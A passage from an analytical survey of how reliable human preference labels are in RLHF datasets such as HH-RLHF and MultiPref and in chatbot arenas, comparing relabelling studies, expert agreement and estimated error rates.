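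The first is plain mislabelling, as in the pair about dating activities where the chosen response recommended nothing. The second is a subjective question with too little context about the user to tell which response is better. For example, when a user asked for more places to visit in San Diego, one response suggested Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggested shops and craft beer.

In the third, annotators apply different criteria. For example, one user wanted a program to read books aloud and mentioned that most of the books were EPUB files. The chosen response asked about budget and format, while the rejected one named some products and broke off mid-sentence. The researchers treat this as a choice between a precise answer and a quick one. Deciding why a label is disputed also takes judgment, though. The user had already given the format, so another reader might have called the label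 a mistake.

The fourth source is a difference in annotators' thresholds, or how strict they are. In one example, a newcomer to a city asked how to meet people. The chosen response offered to connect the user with some service, and the rejected one described sociological studies of friendship. Only a lenient annotator would prefer either.

The last two sources concern the responses. In one pair, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asked whether to go late at night, and both responses discussed the timing. In another, a user explained the joke about why six was afraid of seven. The assistant mentioned the Eight Immortals of Chinese mythology in one response and asked for "the homophone of 'seven' and 'ate'" in the other.

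Yeh and colleagues give the share of each source in two groups of pairs:

| Source of unreliability | Pairs where annotators disagreed | Pairs where both responses were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 4% | 36% |

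This table does not show that mislabelling is rare. An obvious mistake should lead all three annotators to agree that the rejected response is better, and neither column includes such pairs. The last column has 25% under "different criteria", even though everyone agreed that both responses were bad, because the researchers also used that category when annotators pointed to different flaws, such as an incomplete answer on one side and a false claim on the other.

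The 2024 study has a much higher figure for mislabelling, 64%, but that is a percentage of the labels annotators overturned in the group where none of the eight reward models agreed with the original label. This group makes up 7.11% of HH-RLHF, and the annotators saw 40 pairs from it. Even if they had overturned all 40, about 26 would have been mislabelled, which would represent 4.6% of the dataset. Obvious mistakes should also be most common in this group, because all eight models disputed every label in it.

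The researchers' coding may have raised the count of mistakes as well. In the 2025 account, they also counted pairs without an annotator's note as human mistakes, reasoning that a missing note usually meant the mistake was obvious. That is plausible for many pairs, but a tired or unsure annotator could leave the box empty too.

### From 160 pairs to the whole dataset

The 25% needs adjusting to describe HH-RLHF as a whole, because the sample has too many harmless pairs. Yeh and colleagues drew 80 pairs from the helpful part and 80 from the harmless part, but Chehbouni and colleagues count about 73% of the data as helpful.

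To correct for this, researchers multiply the result for each group by the group's share of the dataset and add up the products:

$$D = \sum_g w_g\, d_g$$

$w_g$ is the share of the dataset in group $g$, and $d_g$ is the share of labels that annotators overturned in the sample from that group. Suppose they overturned 35% of the harmless labels and 15% of the helpful ones, which averages to 25% in an evenly split sample. The estimate for the whole dataset would be 0.27 × 35% + 0.73 × 15%, or about 20%. If the two rates were swapped, it would be about 30%.

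The reward-model groups may need a larger correction. If the 160 pairs come from the 2024 study, a quarter of them are from the group where no model agreed with the label, which is only 7.11% of the dataset. Half are from the two groups where at least four models agreed, which make up 74.23% of the dataset. The following table uses invented overturn rates, chosen to give 40 overturned labels out of 160 and so match the published 25%.

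| Models agreeing with the label | Share of dataset | Pairs in sample | Overturned (invented) | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 4.3 points |
| One to three | 18.66% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 5.6 points |
| Four or more | 74.23% | 80 | 4 (5%) | 3.7 points |
| Total | 100% | 160 | 40 (25%) | 13.6% |

At these rates, annotators would overturn only 13.6% of the labels in the dataset. This estimate depends on which groups the 40 overturned labels come from. If annotators overturned a quarter of the labels in every group, the estimate would stay at 25%. If all 40 came from the first group, it would be 7.1%.

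The 2025 paper describes a random draw from the helpful and harmless parts and mentions no reward-model groups. If that description is complete, the second correction isn't needed and the estimate stays near 25%, with a margin of about 7 points from sampling alone. If the researchers reused the 2024 sample, the true figure is probably much lower. I think reuse is somewhat likely because the sample size, answer options and six sources match, but this doesn't prove it.

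A new study could better estimate how much of the whole dataset is mislabelled, using the same number of labels, if annotators spent most of their time on pairs that most models agreed with. In the invented example, one extra overturned label among the 80 such pairs would raise the estimate by 0.9 points, compared with less than 0.2 points for one in the first group.

### A wrong choice or a bad pair

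A label is a wrong choice if the rejected response is better. Swapping the two labels fixes a wrong choice but not a bad pair, in which neither response is acceptable. In the robbery pair, for example, a model trained on either response would learn to help a burglar.

A pair can have both problems, since the annotator could have picked the worse of the two answers to the burglar.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They first read 400 conversations to develop categories, then took a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen harmless conversations and labelled about 4,200 of them by hand. They asked whether the chosen response was acceptable in itself:

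- In 11.8%, the response was acceptable. The model refused to go along with the harmful request, or explained why it was harmful and gave advice.
- In 44.5%, it was harmless only because the model had failed. It repeated the question, produced nonsense or misunderstood the user. One response consisted of an unfilled placeholder where a word should have been.
- In 43.7%, it was harmful. It answered the request or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups.

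The harmless part is about 27% of HH-RLHF, so if the sample is representative, harmful chosen responses make up about 12% of all pairs.

Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately did not challenge the crowdworkers' interpretation of harmlessness, so the 43.7% is not an error rate. Each harmful chosen response could still be the less harmful of its pair, in which case every label would be right. Labels that favour failed responses could also be right. An unfilled placeholder harms nobody, so a worker who preferred it to advice on burglary did what Anthropic had asked, even if developers would rather not train a model on the result.

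The audit can't show that all these labels are right either. The researchers report their "illusion of choice" in 43% of conversations, but that holds only if the workers chose correctly. Some workers may have rejected a good refusal, and to find out, an auditor would have to judge the rejected responses too. So 43.7% is an upper limit on the share of harmlessness pairs in which both responses are harmful, if the researchers classified the chosen responses correctly.

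Some prompts made the comparison almost meaningless because they didn't provoke the model. One worker asked what it would write with alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. If both responses to such a question are harmless, the worker has no good reason to mark either as more harmful, so the label is as arbitrary as the robbery pair's, even though the pair isn't bad in the same way.

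Yeh and colleagues found a smaller share of pairs than the audit did in which both responses contained harmful suggestions. They attributed 39% of their "both are bad" pairs to such suggestions, or about 16 of the 160 pairs they relabelled. Even if all 16 came from the harmless half of the sample, they would make up only 20% of that half, compared with 43.7% in the audit.

The answer options probably explain part of the gap. An annotator who saw two harmful responses, one much worse than the other, could reasonably answer either "both are bad" or "chosen is better". The four options combine the questions of which response is better and whether it is good enough. Future annotators should answer these separately, much as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did.

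### Fifty mathematics questions

Wrong labels should be easier to count in mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used GPT-4o to find the HH-RLHF conversations that asked about mathematics and raised no ethical issues. Three annotators checked the chosen answers in a random sample of 50 of these conversations and found that more than 40% were incorrect.

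The figure covers only mathematics questions. The models that wrote the responses were bad at arithmetic by current standards, and there is no reason to expect the same result for advice on gifts or travel. The sample is also small. More than 40% of 50 answers is at least 21, and 21 would give a 95% interval of about 29% to 56%.

The annotators marked an example as incorrect if the chosen answer was inaccurate, whatever the rejected answer said. Góral and colleagues' examples therefore include very different kinds of pairs. In one, the user asked for the square root of 9, and the worker wrongly chose a response that suggested 3.16 over one that said 3. In another, the user wanted to solve 23z + 3 = 10, for which the answer is 7/23, or about 0.30. The chosen response arrived at 0.7 and the rejected one at about 2.6. Both are wrong, but the chosen answer is closer, so its label is defensible.

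A third example begins with 27 + 10 and turns into an exchange of insults, in which the assistant claims to be a smartphone that doesn't know maths. Neither final response attempts the sum, so correctness doesn't determine which one the worker should have chosen.

We can infer little about the workers' accuracy from the 40% figure, because a similar figure could arise without any labelling mistakes. Suppose that each response is wrong 65% of the time, independently of the other, and that workers always choose a correct answer when there is one. The chosen answer would then be wrong only when both responses are wrong, which would happen in 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of pairs.

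If workers instead ignored correctness and effectively chose at random, 42% of all responses would have to be wrong for 42% of chosen answers to be wrong. Exactly one response would be correct in 2 × 0.42 × 0.58, or about 49%, of pairs. Workers would choose the wrong one in half of those, so about 24% of the labels would be wrong. The same 42% error rate among chosen answers could therefore come from perfect workers or from workers who ignored correctness. Checking the 50 rejected answers as well would help considerably in telling which is the case.

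Góral and colleagues suspect that people follow instructions too readily when none of the options is right. They gave 50 people a 30-question arithmetic quiz in which three questions had no correct option, though participants could type their own answer. The researchers report that participants spotted 2.02 of the three on average. This conflicts with their published breakdown, in which 14 people spotted none and 15 missed exactly one, because the average could then be at most 1.86.

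The quiz is an imperfect model of HH-RLHF. Its participants could write in the right answer, while Anthropic's workers were there to compare two responses, so it was sensible for them to choose the less wrong one. Góral and colleagues point to a better arrangement at Meta, whose annotators for the Llama 3.1 models could write their own answer when the existing ones were unsatisfactory. The new answer can then serve as the chosen response, which makes a bad pair useful.

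### Labels from GPT-4

Machine relabelling covers far more pairs. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair four times. In a training set of 76,256 pairs, GPT-4 preferred the rejected response at least three times out of four for 27.5% of pairs and split two to two on another 3.1%.

The 27.5% is close to the 25% from the human relabelling, but this may be a coincidence. The prompt that Liu and colleagues print always puts the chosen response first. If GPT-4 tends to favour the first response, as some language-model judges do, it would have confirmed too many of the original labels. Asking it four times in the same order doesn't correct for that. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the crowdworkers judged the harmlessness pairs on harm alone, so part of the disagreement on those pairs comes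 from the different instructions.

The training set doesn't seem to be a cross-section of HH-RLHF either. It is about half the size of the full dataset, and Liu and colleagues removed only 0.8% of it as toxic. They classed 39% of a separate test set of 2,307 harmless pairs as toxic, close to the 43.7% of chosen responses that Chehbouni and colleagues judged harmful by hand. At that 39% rate, roughly a tenth of the training set should have been toxic if harmless pairs made up 27% of it.

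GPT-4's disagreement with the crowd also varied between the helpful test sets, which a single error rate for HH-RLHF would hide. GPT-4 preferred the rejected response in 23% of pairs in the "base" set and 42% in the "online" set. Anthropic collected the online data later, using models it kept improving with human feedback. Their responses may have been closer in quality and so harder to compare.

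*RLTHF* (2025), a paper on reducing human labelling, gives another figure for HH-RLHF, 25%. Its researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped the 25% that the model contradicted. Nobody rechecked those pairs, so the figure measures how often the model disagreed with the original labels.

*Value Imprint* (2024) also annotated HH-RLHF, but did not test its preference labels. Five researchers coded 6,501 preferences for the human values in them and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 after several rounds of discussion. That is much higher than the kappa of 0.46 for which response is better, but the task was different and the researchers had first agreed on a detailed codebook.

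### The figures side by side

| Study | Sample | Who or what supplied the reference | Figure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 320 pairs, probably harder than average | Anthropic's researchers | 37% disagreement | A disagreement rate for that sample |
| Yeh and colleagues, 2024 | The whole dataset | Eight reward models | No model agrees on 7.11%; one to three agree on 18.66% | A list of pairs for people to check |
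| Yeh and colleagues, 2024 | Overturned labels among 40 pairs that no model agreed with | Three annotators, with the researchers classifying the causes | 64% mislabelling | The main cause of overturned labels in that group |
| Yeh and colleagues, 2025 | 160 pairs, half helpful and half harmless | Majority of three lab members | Rejected response better in 25%; both bad in 25% | A rough disagreement rate, which needs weighting |
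| Chehbouni and colleagues | About 4,200 chosen harmless responses | The researchers | 11.8% acceptable, 44.5% unhelpful, 43.7% harmful | The quality of chosen responses in the harmless part |
| Góral and colleagues | 50 mathematics conversations | Three annotators | Over 40% of chosen answers incorrect | The accuracy of chosen answers to mathematics questions |
| Liu and colleagues | 76,256 training pairs | GPT-4, at least three times out of four | Rejected response better in 27.5% | GPT-4's disagreement with the crowd under different instructions |
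| *RLTHF* | HH-RLHF labels | A reward model trained on the same labels | 25% contradicted | How often that model failed to reproduce its training labels |

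## How often do experts overturn votes in chatbot arenas?

In a chatbot arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, or for "tie" or "both are bad". The operators use the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard, and developers can use the same votes as preference pairs to train reward models.

The builders of four arenas have had experts check samples of votes. Individual experts disagreed with 14% to 28% of the votes in most comparisons, and with 44% in one that counted ties. Surge AI, a company that sells data annotation, claims to have disagreed with 52%.

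### Experts who worked blind

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the arena that the others are based on. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, and the team planned to release more than 100,000 of them as a preference dataset. To check the votes, the team drew random battles (comparisons between two models) from two matchups: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta, and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The team reports a sample of 160 battles. This is probably the number in each matchup, since most of the percentages for GPT-3.5-Turbo are possible with 160 battles but not with 80.

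The two experts were graduate students at Berkeley. They saw the prompts and answers without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the team asked them to check facts with a search engine. They spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| User and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
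| User and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

A single expert would therefore have overturned between 17% and 27% of the votes. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts without a right answer. In one battle, a user pasted a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B added two paragraphs of explanation, and a reader could reasonably prefer either.

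The experts agreed with each other more often than with the users. Chiang and colleagues put this gap at 5 to 10 points and attribute it mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the gap varies widely by matchup, and is about 14 points for Llama-2-13B but only 1 point for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Experts disagreed with even fewer votes in BigCodeArena, where visitors can run two models' programs before voting. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave 470 sessions, drawn at random from about 4,700, to two programmers with more than five years of experience. The programmers worked blind, ran all the code, and had ten minutes per session. They agreed with the original vote in 80.4% and 86.0% of sessions. On average, that is 83.2%, the same rate at which they agreed with each other.

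These voters weren't typical arena visitors, though. Zhuo and colleagues kept only sessions with at least two exchanges in which the code had been run, and some of the votes came from 15 volunteer experts they recruited and gave detailed guidelines. Running a program also exposes failures that are easy to miss when reading the code. When the experts still disagreed, often both programs worked but handled input or errors differently.

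### Who made the mistakes?

When three people choose between two answers and don't all agree, exactly one of them is in the minority. The agreement rates between each pair therefore show how often each person was alone, provided that everyone picked a winner. In the Llama-2-13B battles, the user disagreed with expert 1 in 27.2% of cases and with expert 2 in 22.2%, while the experts disagreed with each other in 10.2%. Both experts would therefore have overturned the user's vote in (27.2 + 22.2 − 10.2) / 2, or about 20%, of these battles.

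The two experts can still share a mistake, or one of them can share the user's. The three-annotator formula, derived earlier for estimating error rates without a perfect reference, allows for this if people err independently. For the users in the same matchup it gives

$$(1 - 2e)^2 = \frac{0.456 \times 0.556}{0.796} = 0.319$$

so the users' error rate $e$ is about 22%. The table applies the same calculations to the other comparisons.

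| Comparison | Both experts overturned the vote | Estimated error rate of voters | Of expert 1 | Of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B matchup | 20% | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo matchup | 11% | 13% | 17% | 5% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 8% | 9% | 13% | 6% |

In two of the three rows, one of the experts has a higher estimated error rate than the users whose votes they were checking. Chance could easily explain this in the GPT-3.5-Turbo matchup, where expert 1 disagreed with both other raters in about 24 battles and the user did so in about 18. The formula counts both carelessness and unusual taste as error, so either could raise an expert's rate.

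The Chatbot Arena rows are only illustrative, because Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties. Their published rates are consistent with everyone picking a winner each time, but don't prove it. The evidence is better for BigCodeArena. Its voters had four options, but Zhuo and colleagues report kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between voters and experts, which imply a chance agreement of about 50%. Chance agreement would be 50% if voters and experts used only two options equally often, and lower if they often chose ties. Ties therefore probably had little effect on the BigCodeArena results.

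The formula also assumes that people err equally often whichever answer is better, which is doubtful when one model wins most of the time. Expert 1 preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 89.4% of battles, expert 2 in 86.9%, and the users in 81.2%. If nobody answered "tie", a person who always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with expert 1 in 89% of battles, while the actual users agreed with expert 1 in 73%.

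In this matchup, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was about −0.07 between the users and expert 1, 0.18 between the users and expert 2, and 0.51 between the experts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the users' kappas were 0.20 with expert 1 and 0.42 with expert 2, while the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.16.

Kappas tend to be low when nearly all judgments are the same, so these figures don't mean that users were guessing. Users usually recognised the stronger model, which is what matters for a leaderboard. But anyone who already knew that GPT-4-Turbo won most of its battles against Llama-2-13B would have learned almost nothing about expert 1's preference from a single user's vote. This is a problem for anyone using each vote to label a preference pair.

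### When ties count

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) studied Chatbot Arena battles in which users had uploaded an image. Three experts, all PhD students, labelled the same 100 battles, and the paper reports agreement both with and without ties.

| Who agreed with whom | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Users and experts | 72% | 56% |
| Experts with each other | 77% | 59% |

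An expert would thus have overturned 28% of votes with ties excluded, or 44% with ties included. The experts disagreed with each other almost as often, at 23% and 41%, so careless users can't explain most of the 44%. If every expert is equally reliable, the three-annotator formula gives an error rate of about 20% for users and 13% for experts, with ties excluded. The sample was only 100 battles, so the agreement rates behind these figures could be off by 8 to 10 points.

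Chou and colleagues also tested whether expert votes would change the leaderboard. They sampled five English-language battles for each pair of models, and four PhD students provided 516 labels. The researchers calculated Bradley-Terry scores from the expert labels and compared them with scores from the users' votes. The correlation was 0.88 for the scores and 0.87 for the model rankings.

A leaderboard can still rank models correctly when many votes are wrong, if the errors are random. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 80% of its battles and another in 60%, and users get a random fifth of all votes wrong. The first model would win 68% of its votes and the second 56%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Developers who use those votes as preference pairs would still have one wrong label in five.

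### Reviewers who graded the vote

On the *SciArena* platform (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two answers with citations. Three of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 150 votes, 50 each. They didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them. Of the remaining 133, they considered 98 (74%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17%) vague and 12 (9%) wrong.

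Reviewers called a vote vague if the choice was acceptable but another could also be justified, and wrong if they expected most reviewers to disagree with it. Only one person reviewed each vote, so nobody tested that expectation.

Between 8% and 19% of all 150 votes could be wrong, depending on how many of the 17 missing votes were wrong. Those votes were probably on more specialised questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. For the other 133 votes, sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 15%.

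The 9% isn't comparable with the disagreement rates from the other arenas. The reviewers were grading the votes, so they evidently knew how each user had voted and may have accepted choices they wouldn't have made themselves. If they had worked blind and chosen differently from the users on half of the 23 vague votes, they would have disagreed with about 18% of the 133 votes.

Disagreement was also 18% in another check by the same team, which used votes from an earlier stage. In that stage, 102 researchers voted on the platform after an hour of training, and a second expert with a similar background independently judged 400 of the same examples. When the original annotators judged examples again at least two weeks later, they repeated their choice 94% of the time, compared with 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. This suggests that much of the 18% came from lasting differences in judgment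 rather than slips.

### Surge AI's 52%

In a blog post about LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Surge AI reports that it analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The heading above that figure, "52% Wrong", treats the disagreement rate as an error rate.

The post gives two examples. In one, a user preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, although she says it on arriving in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64). These factual mistakes fit Chiang and colleagues' view that users overlook such errors, but two chosen examples can't show how common the errors are.

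Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, who judged them, how it treated ties, or whether the judges knew the original vote. It has a commercial interest in the result because it sells paid annotation, and it criticises the arena for relying on "unpaid labor from uncontrolled volunteers". The four arena teams had the opposite interest because each was checking its own platform, but they published at least an outline of their methods.

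Surge AI also claims that the arena has no quality control and that users vote after two seconds, but it gives no measurements of voting time. Chiang and colleagues developed a test for suspicious users, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. The test could remove some people who vote without reading, but it wouldn't catch someone who misses the same factual errors as most users, because that person's votes would look normal.

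According to Surge AI, LMArena's leaders acknowledge that voters favour length and emojis, and say they correct for this. Chou and colleagues describe one such correction, which adds features such as answer length to the Bradley-Terry model to reduce their effect on the chatbots' scores. This may improve the leaderboard, but it doesn't change individual votes, so the user's choice in the cake pan battle would still be a wrong label in a training set.

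### What could explain the difference?

The number of votes can't explain it. With 500 randomly chosen votes, the margin of error is only about 4 points.

If Surge AI's judges and the users always had to pick a winner, 52% disagreement is about what coin flips would produce. Votes in general are unlikely to be that uninformative. In Chatbot Arena, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, where coin flips would have given about 50%. Users also probably didn't consistently favour attractive answers over accurate ones, because the leaderboard from their votes resembled the experts' leaderboard in VisionArena too closely for that.

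Ties could explain much of the difference. VisionArena's experts disagreed with 44% of votes when ties counted, only 8 points below Surge AI's rate. For example, a user and a judge could disagree in 260 of 500 battles (52%) but name opposite winners in only 60 (12%), out of 250 where both picked a winner. In another 175, only one of them would pick a winner, and in the remaining 25 disagreements, one would answer "tie" and the other "both are bad". Strict fact-checkers may be especially likely to reject both answers when a user picks the less bad one.

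The choice of votes could matter just as much. A company looking for factual errors might select questions with checkable answers, or battles where a long and heavily formatted answer won. Surge AI's main example of gaming the leaderboard is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it says Meta tuned for the arena. If many of the 500 votes were for that model, the disagreement rate would be a poor estimate of the rate across the whole arena.

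Even a fair sample of arena votes might produce more disagreement than Chiang and colleagues found. The arena shows visitors more battles between models of similar strength, because those rankings are the least certain. One of the matchups Chiang and colleagues checked, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, was much easier to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers also agreed with each other less often on harder comparisons. Surge AI may have checked answers from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder for users to notice, since Llama 4 came out more than a year after Chiang and colleagues' data. But difficulty isn't the only factor, because users agreed with the experts slightly less often in the Llama-2-13B matchup than in the closer one.

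Longer fact-checking would reveal more wrong votes, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chiang and colleagues' two experts also used a search engine, for several minutes per battle, and neither overturned more than about 27% of the votes. For fact-checking to explain the whole difference, Surge AI's judges would have had to check much more thoroughly, or judge questions where facts mattered much more.

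Reviewers who know the original vote could overturn more or fewer votes than blind reviewers would. SciArena's reviewers may have accepted votes they were unsure about, and so called fewer wrong. Surge AI's judges would have overturned more if they could see which answer had won and were looking for flaws in it.

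## Do experts agree with each other, and are they the right standard?

Two experts who judge the same preference pair often give different answers. In MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs, the two experts differed on 50.1% of pairs. Professionals comparing work from their own occupation agree more often, but still only 71% of the time in one large project. How useful an expert's label is depends on whether the choice between the two responses is a matter of fact, of missing information, or of taste and values.

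### Two experts and two crowdworkers

The MultiPref paper assumed that annotators within each group would not vary, and left it to others to check. Jha tested this in a single-author preprint from August 2026 and found the assumption false.

"Expert" has a loose meaning here. According to Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref's creators judged expertise by education, such as whether an annotator had a bachelor's or graduate degree. All 189 annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. People with degrees may read more carefully, but a degree doesn't qualify them to check an answer about an unfamiliar subject.

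Each group had only two annotators, so it had a majority only when both agreed. Jha's main analysis therefore uses the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2% they chose opposite winners, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

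To include the remaining pairs, researchers need a rule for groups that split, and the result depends heavily on that rule:

| What the analysis does with a split group | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Counts the group as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Takes A if either annotator chose it, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Takes A if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% |
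| Takes B if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% |

The groups contradict each other on about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where both are unanimous and 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs. The count is the same in both cases because, if every split counts as a tie, the groups can contradict each other only where both are unanimous.

The 29.8% has a different origin, which is the rule that settles split votes in favour of A. Suppose both experts prefer B, while one crowdworker prefers A and the other prefers B. The rule makes the crowd's label A, so the pair counts as a reversal even though three of the four annotators preferred B. The rule creates many of these conflicts because MultiPref has 1.78 labels for B for every label for A.

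Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest. That seems right if every pair must have a winner. But many of the split pairs may be toss-ups on which larger groups would also tie, so the rate across the whole dataset could be below 9.2%.

The 9.2% also doesn't show that experts judge differently from crowdworkers, because the reversals in MultiPref could come from ordinary variation between individuals. Suppose four interchangeable annotators never answer "tie" and agree with each other 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and equally common, each has an error rate of about 18%. If they are split into two groups of two, both groups will be unanimous on 49% of pairs, and they will choose opposite winners on 9.2% of those. A researcher could test this explanation by regrouping the MultiPref labels so that each side has one expert and one crowdworker,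 then checking whether reversals become rarer. Jha doesn't report this comparison.

Crowdworkers don't seem to agree with each other much more often than the experts do. If pairs that are easy for one group tend to be easy for the other, the published figures imply that the two crowdworkers agreed on at most about 55% of pairs, compared with 49.9% for the experts.

In Jha's results, the groups' labels differed about as often when the two models were close in quality (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%), whereas other studies find more agreement on easier comparisons. These rates average about 50%, which matches the result of the rule that takes A first and otherwise a tie, so that rule may be hiding a trend.

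### Authors against recruited experts

Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. Its authors and recruited experts had both rated 292 of the same comparisons. On the 246 where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time (about 21 cases).

This is about the rate to expect from any two MT-Bench labellers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, two people disagreed on 37% of first-turn votes and 33% of second-turn votes when ties counted. These rates are comparable if most groups contained only one person, whose vote is unanimous by default. That seems likely, since 84% of the comparisons passed the unanimity test, compared with 27.6% in MultiPref. The benchmark's authors don't appear to judge by a noticeably different standard from other labellers.

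MT-Bench's labellers weren't always firm in their choices either. When they disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them its judgment. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something, and others may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation.

### Stable rankings, unstable labels

Jha got the same ranking of MultiPref's six models from the experts' labels as from the crowd's. The order of MT-Bench's six models also stayed the same.

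A ranking can stay the same despite many reversed labels because each model's win rate averages thousands of comparisons, about 3,500 per model in MultiPref. If the crowd gives a model 150 wins that the experts would not, and denies it 140 that they would, its win rate rises by only 0.3 points. The actual shifts ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points.

Luck also helped keep the six models in the same order. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance of some change in the order would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. So a stable order among six models is weak evidence that the choice of annotators doesn't matter.

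Developers can't rely on this averaging when they train a reward model, because they fit it to individual labels. For example, if one group mostly reverses labels in favour of long answers, the reward model can learn to favour length. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between annotator groups, but did not train any to test this.

Jha did test AI judges, which are language models that compare two responses in place of a person. Three open-weight models each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders. On the pairs where a judge gave the same answer both times, it agreed more with the crowd than with the experts:

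| Judge | Agreement with crowd | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% |

When Jha included the pairs on which the judges contradicted themselves, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. Swapping the order of the responses had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs.

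The cause of the lean is unclear. Jha first suspected noise, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least. Developers may have caused the lean by training these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not check this. Ties might also contribute. If the experts split more often than the crowd and the analysis counted those splits as ties, a judge that usually picks a winner would match the experts less often.

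### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone expressed only a slight preference or a tie. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

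The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and categorized the causes of the divergence. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
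| Literary or aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Whether the content is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model should claim it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref probably has more disputes about safety and refusals because some of its prompts come from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data.

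Only the last row concerns error. Multiplying its values by the share of divergent pairs suggests that about 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset have a disagreement that involves a faulty response. The estimate is rough because the researchers read no more than 150 divergent pairs from each dataset. It also leaves out every pair where all the annotators missed the same mistake.

The row counts errors in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. Zhang and colleagues explain that an annotator may miss an error in a response or think it matters less than another annotator does. Their taxonomy has no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button or didn't read to the end. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, so if an annotator chose carelessly between a long answer and a short one, the result could look like a disagreement about length. The table therefore shows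 what the annotators could reasonably have disagreed about, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

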